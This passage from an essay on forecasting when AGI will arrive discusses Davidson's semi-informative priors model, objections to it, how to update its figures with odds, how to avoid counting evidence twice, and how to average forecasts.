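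Davidson also calculated that ruling out AGI up to 2025 lowers his central estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 from 8.0 to 4.6 per cent. AGI did not arrive by 2025, so his model now gives the lower figure with its 2021 inputs. Most of the drop comes from having only 11 of the 16 years left.

Some of those inputs are out of date. Davidson cautiously assumed that the most expensive training run up to 2036 would use $100 million of compute, but OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than that. Faster growth in compute raises the future chance of AGI only if it continues, because the growth that has already happened counts as extra failed trials.

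### Objections to the model

One commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* called the prior "useless", arguing that it makes no sense to talk about a clear-cut first trial, let alone to give it a probability that affects all later ones. The post's author defended treating AGI as a series of trials on the grounds that people often use Laplace's rule for events that have never happened.

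Davidson has a better reply, that the method doesn't need the trials. A forecaster can treat the resulting curve as a direct estimate of how long AGI might take and judge whether it looks sensible. He thinks other reasonable curves would change the probability of AGI by 2036 by less than a factor of two, though he admits his argument for this isn't conclusive. The objection still partly applies to the number 1/300, because nobody has measured it.

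The model also makes success more likely in the first year of research than in any later year, which is plainly wrong if AGI requires many separate achievements. Davidson tested a version in which AGI requires completing multiple independent tasks, keeping the chance of AGI in the first hundred years at 25 per cent. This raised his calendar-year figure for 2036 from 4.2 per cent to 5.4 per cent with two tasks and 6.9 per cent with a hundred, because the extra tasks shift probability from the early decades to later ones.

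But that version assumes nothing about how many tasks remain. Suppose a forecaster knew that three independent tasks remained and used Laplace's generous rule for each. The chance of finishing all three by 2036 would then be 0.2³, or 0.8 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for a single task. Each task counts as hard in this model because AI research had not completed it in 64 years, and success at other tasks doesn't make it look easier. In practice one advance often helps with several tasks, so the true chance of finishing all three should be higher.

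A reader of the report defended Laplace's rule on the grounds that the Dartmouth participants were very optimistic. One reply is to give their optimism some weight and then update on the years since. Suppose someone in 1956 gave equal weight to Laplace's *p* = 1/2 and to *p* = 1/300. The chance of 70 years without AGI was 1/71 under Laplace's rule and 299/369 under the alternative, so by 2026 the weight on Laplace's rule would have fallen from 50 per cent to less than 2 per cent.

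*Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, a summary published by Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), lists Hájek, the philosopher who wrote on reference classes, and Hanson among the full report's reviewers. One reviewer objected to combining many uncertain distributions into a single probability because that hides how little confidence anyone should have in the result. Davidson agreed that this can matter for decisions.

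His example has five equally plausible forecasts, four of which put AGI far away and one near. Funding safety research is worth 3 if AGI is near and 0 if it is far, while not funding it is worth 1 either way. Funding it is worth 0.6 on average, so someone who maximizes average value won't fund it. But someone who wants to minimize the largest possible regret will, because funding it can turn out worse by at most 1, while not funding it can turn out worse by 2.

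Another comment under *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* suggests a test of the approach. If the prior suits AGI, it should also suit other ambitious technologies in the same reference classes, such as mind reading or a large extension of human life. Davidson proposes looking at what people in 1920 expected to be the great developments of the century. If someone then had listed 20 technologies that serious fields were trying to build, and Davidson's central figure of 1/300 was right for each, about four would have appeared by 2000. If many more did, that figure is too low.

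### Adding current trends and expert forecasts

Davidson's model deliberately leaves out what AI systems can do. In 2021 he thought this made its probability of AGI in the next few years too high, since the systems of the time were far from AGI. The evidence is more mixed in 2026, since progress on software tasks has been fast but the best systems are still unreliable at real research.

Odds are one way to add such evidence. The 5 per cent chance for the next ten years is odds of 1 to 19. The forecaster estimates how many times more likely the progress since 2019 would be if AGI were less than ten years away than if it were further off, then multiplies the odds by that number. Multiplying by five gives odds of 5 to 19, or a 21 per cent chance. Multiplying by two gives 10 per cent, and by twenty, 51 per cent. Past intervals don't supply this number, which depends on how well success at software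 tasks predicts success at everything else.

Suppose the forecaster then reads a survey of experts who expect AGI soon and triples the odds again, to 15 to 19, or 44 per cent. If the experts based their answers on the same progress, the survey adds almost nothing, and the forecaster should have stayed close to 21 per cent. The survey justifies another adjustment only if the experts know something the forecaster hasn't already used, such as unpublished results.

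It helps to write down which evidence each estimate already contains.

| Estimate | Evidence already in it |
|---|---|
| Mixture of 5, 42 and 73 years | Three AI successes, and whatever influenced the weights |
| Lindy's law from the transformer | No equally large advance since 2017 |
| Davidson's model with calendar years | No AGI since 1956, and the record of other technologies |
| Davidson's model with compute | The same, plus growth in compute |
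| Extrapolation of test results | Recent progress of AI systems |
| Expert forecasts | Possibly all of the above |

Forecasters can easily count the same evidence twice when they use a mixture. One who gives the transformer's five years a weight of 60 per cent because AI is moving quickly, then raises the resulting probability for the same reason, has made this mistake. Raising Davidson's compute-based figure to account for growth in compute would also be double counting, although new test results may still justify a change.

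In a review with figures from 2022, Epoch AI's weighted average of five explicit models gave a 27 per cent chance of AGI or a similarly transformative AI by 2050, and its average of five forecasts from people gave 57 per cent. Epoch AI points out that the people may already have taken the models into account, so averaging the two figures could give the models more influence than intended. Samotsvety, a team of successful forecasters whose estimate Epoch AI's staff trusted most, had recently moved its forecast earlier, largely because it relied less on outside-view models. Adding Davidson's model to the team's forecast at full weight would partly undo that judgement.

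In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Alexander keeps some probability for dates after 2045, partly to allow for the views of people who argue from the outside view. Averaging his forecast with an outside-view estimate would count their argument twice.

The combined probability also depends on the method of averaging. If one forecast is 1 per cent and another is 50, their ordinary average is 25.5 per cent. Averaging the odds, by multiplying them and taking the square root, gives about 9 per cent. The ordinary average suits a forecaster who thinks one of the two models is right but doesn't know which. Averaging the odds gives more influence to a forecast near zero, which is reasonable only if whoever made it has good grounds for being so sure. Epoch AI used the ordinary average for the models and averaged odds for the people, and found that the choice of method affected the combined dates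 more than the weights did.

Another way to avoid counting evidence twice is to use each kind of evidence only where it applies. Trends in current systems are the best guide if LLMs are enough for AGI, and past waits for new ideas are more useful if they aren't. Suppose a forecaster gives each possibility 50 per cent. From current trends, she puts the chance of AGI within ten years at 60 per cent if LLMs are enough. If they aren't, Lindy's law counted from modern deep learning, with five years for development, gives 5/21, or 24 per cent. The total is

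0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.24 = 42 per cent.

If she puts the chance that LLMs are enough at only 20 per cent, the total is 31 per cent. Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, would object to separating the two cases so sharply. He thinks extrapolating from current LLMs may work even if they fall short, because a new paradigm would probably begin where they stopped and continue at the same pace. That would raise the 24 per cent, but only if laboratories find the replacement quickly.

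The forecaster can then compare her total with Davidson's model without averaging the two. To justify raising 5 per cent to 42 per cent, she would need evidence outside the model that is about 14 times as likely if AGI is less than ten years away as if it isn't. To justify 31 per cent, she would need evidence that is about nine times as likely. If she can't point to evidence that strong, she should lower her estimate or explain why 5 per cent was too low a starting point.
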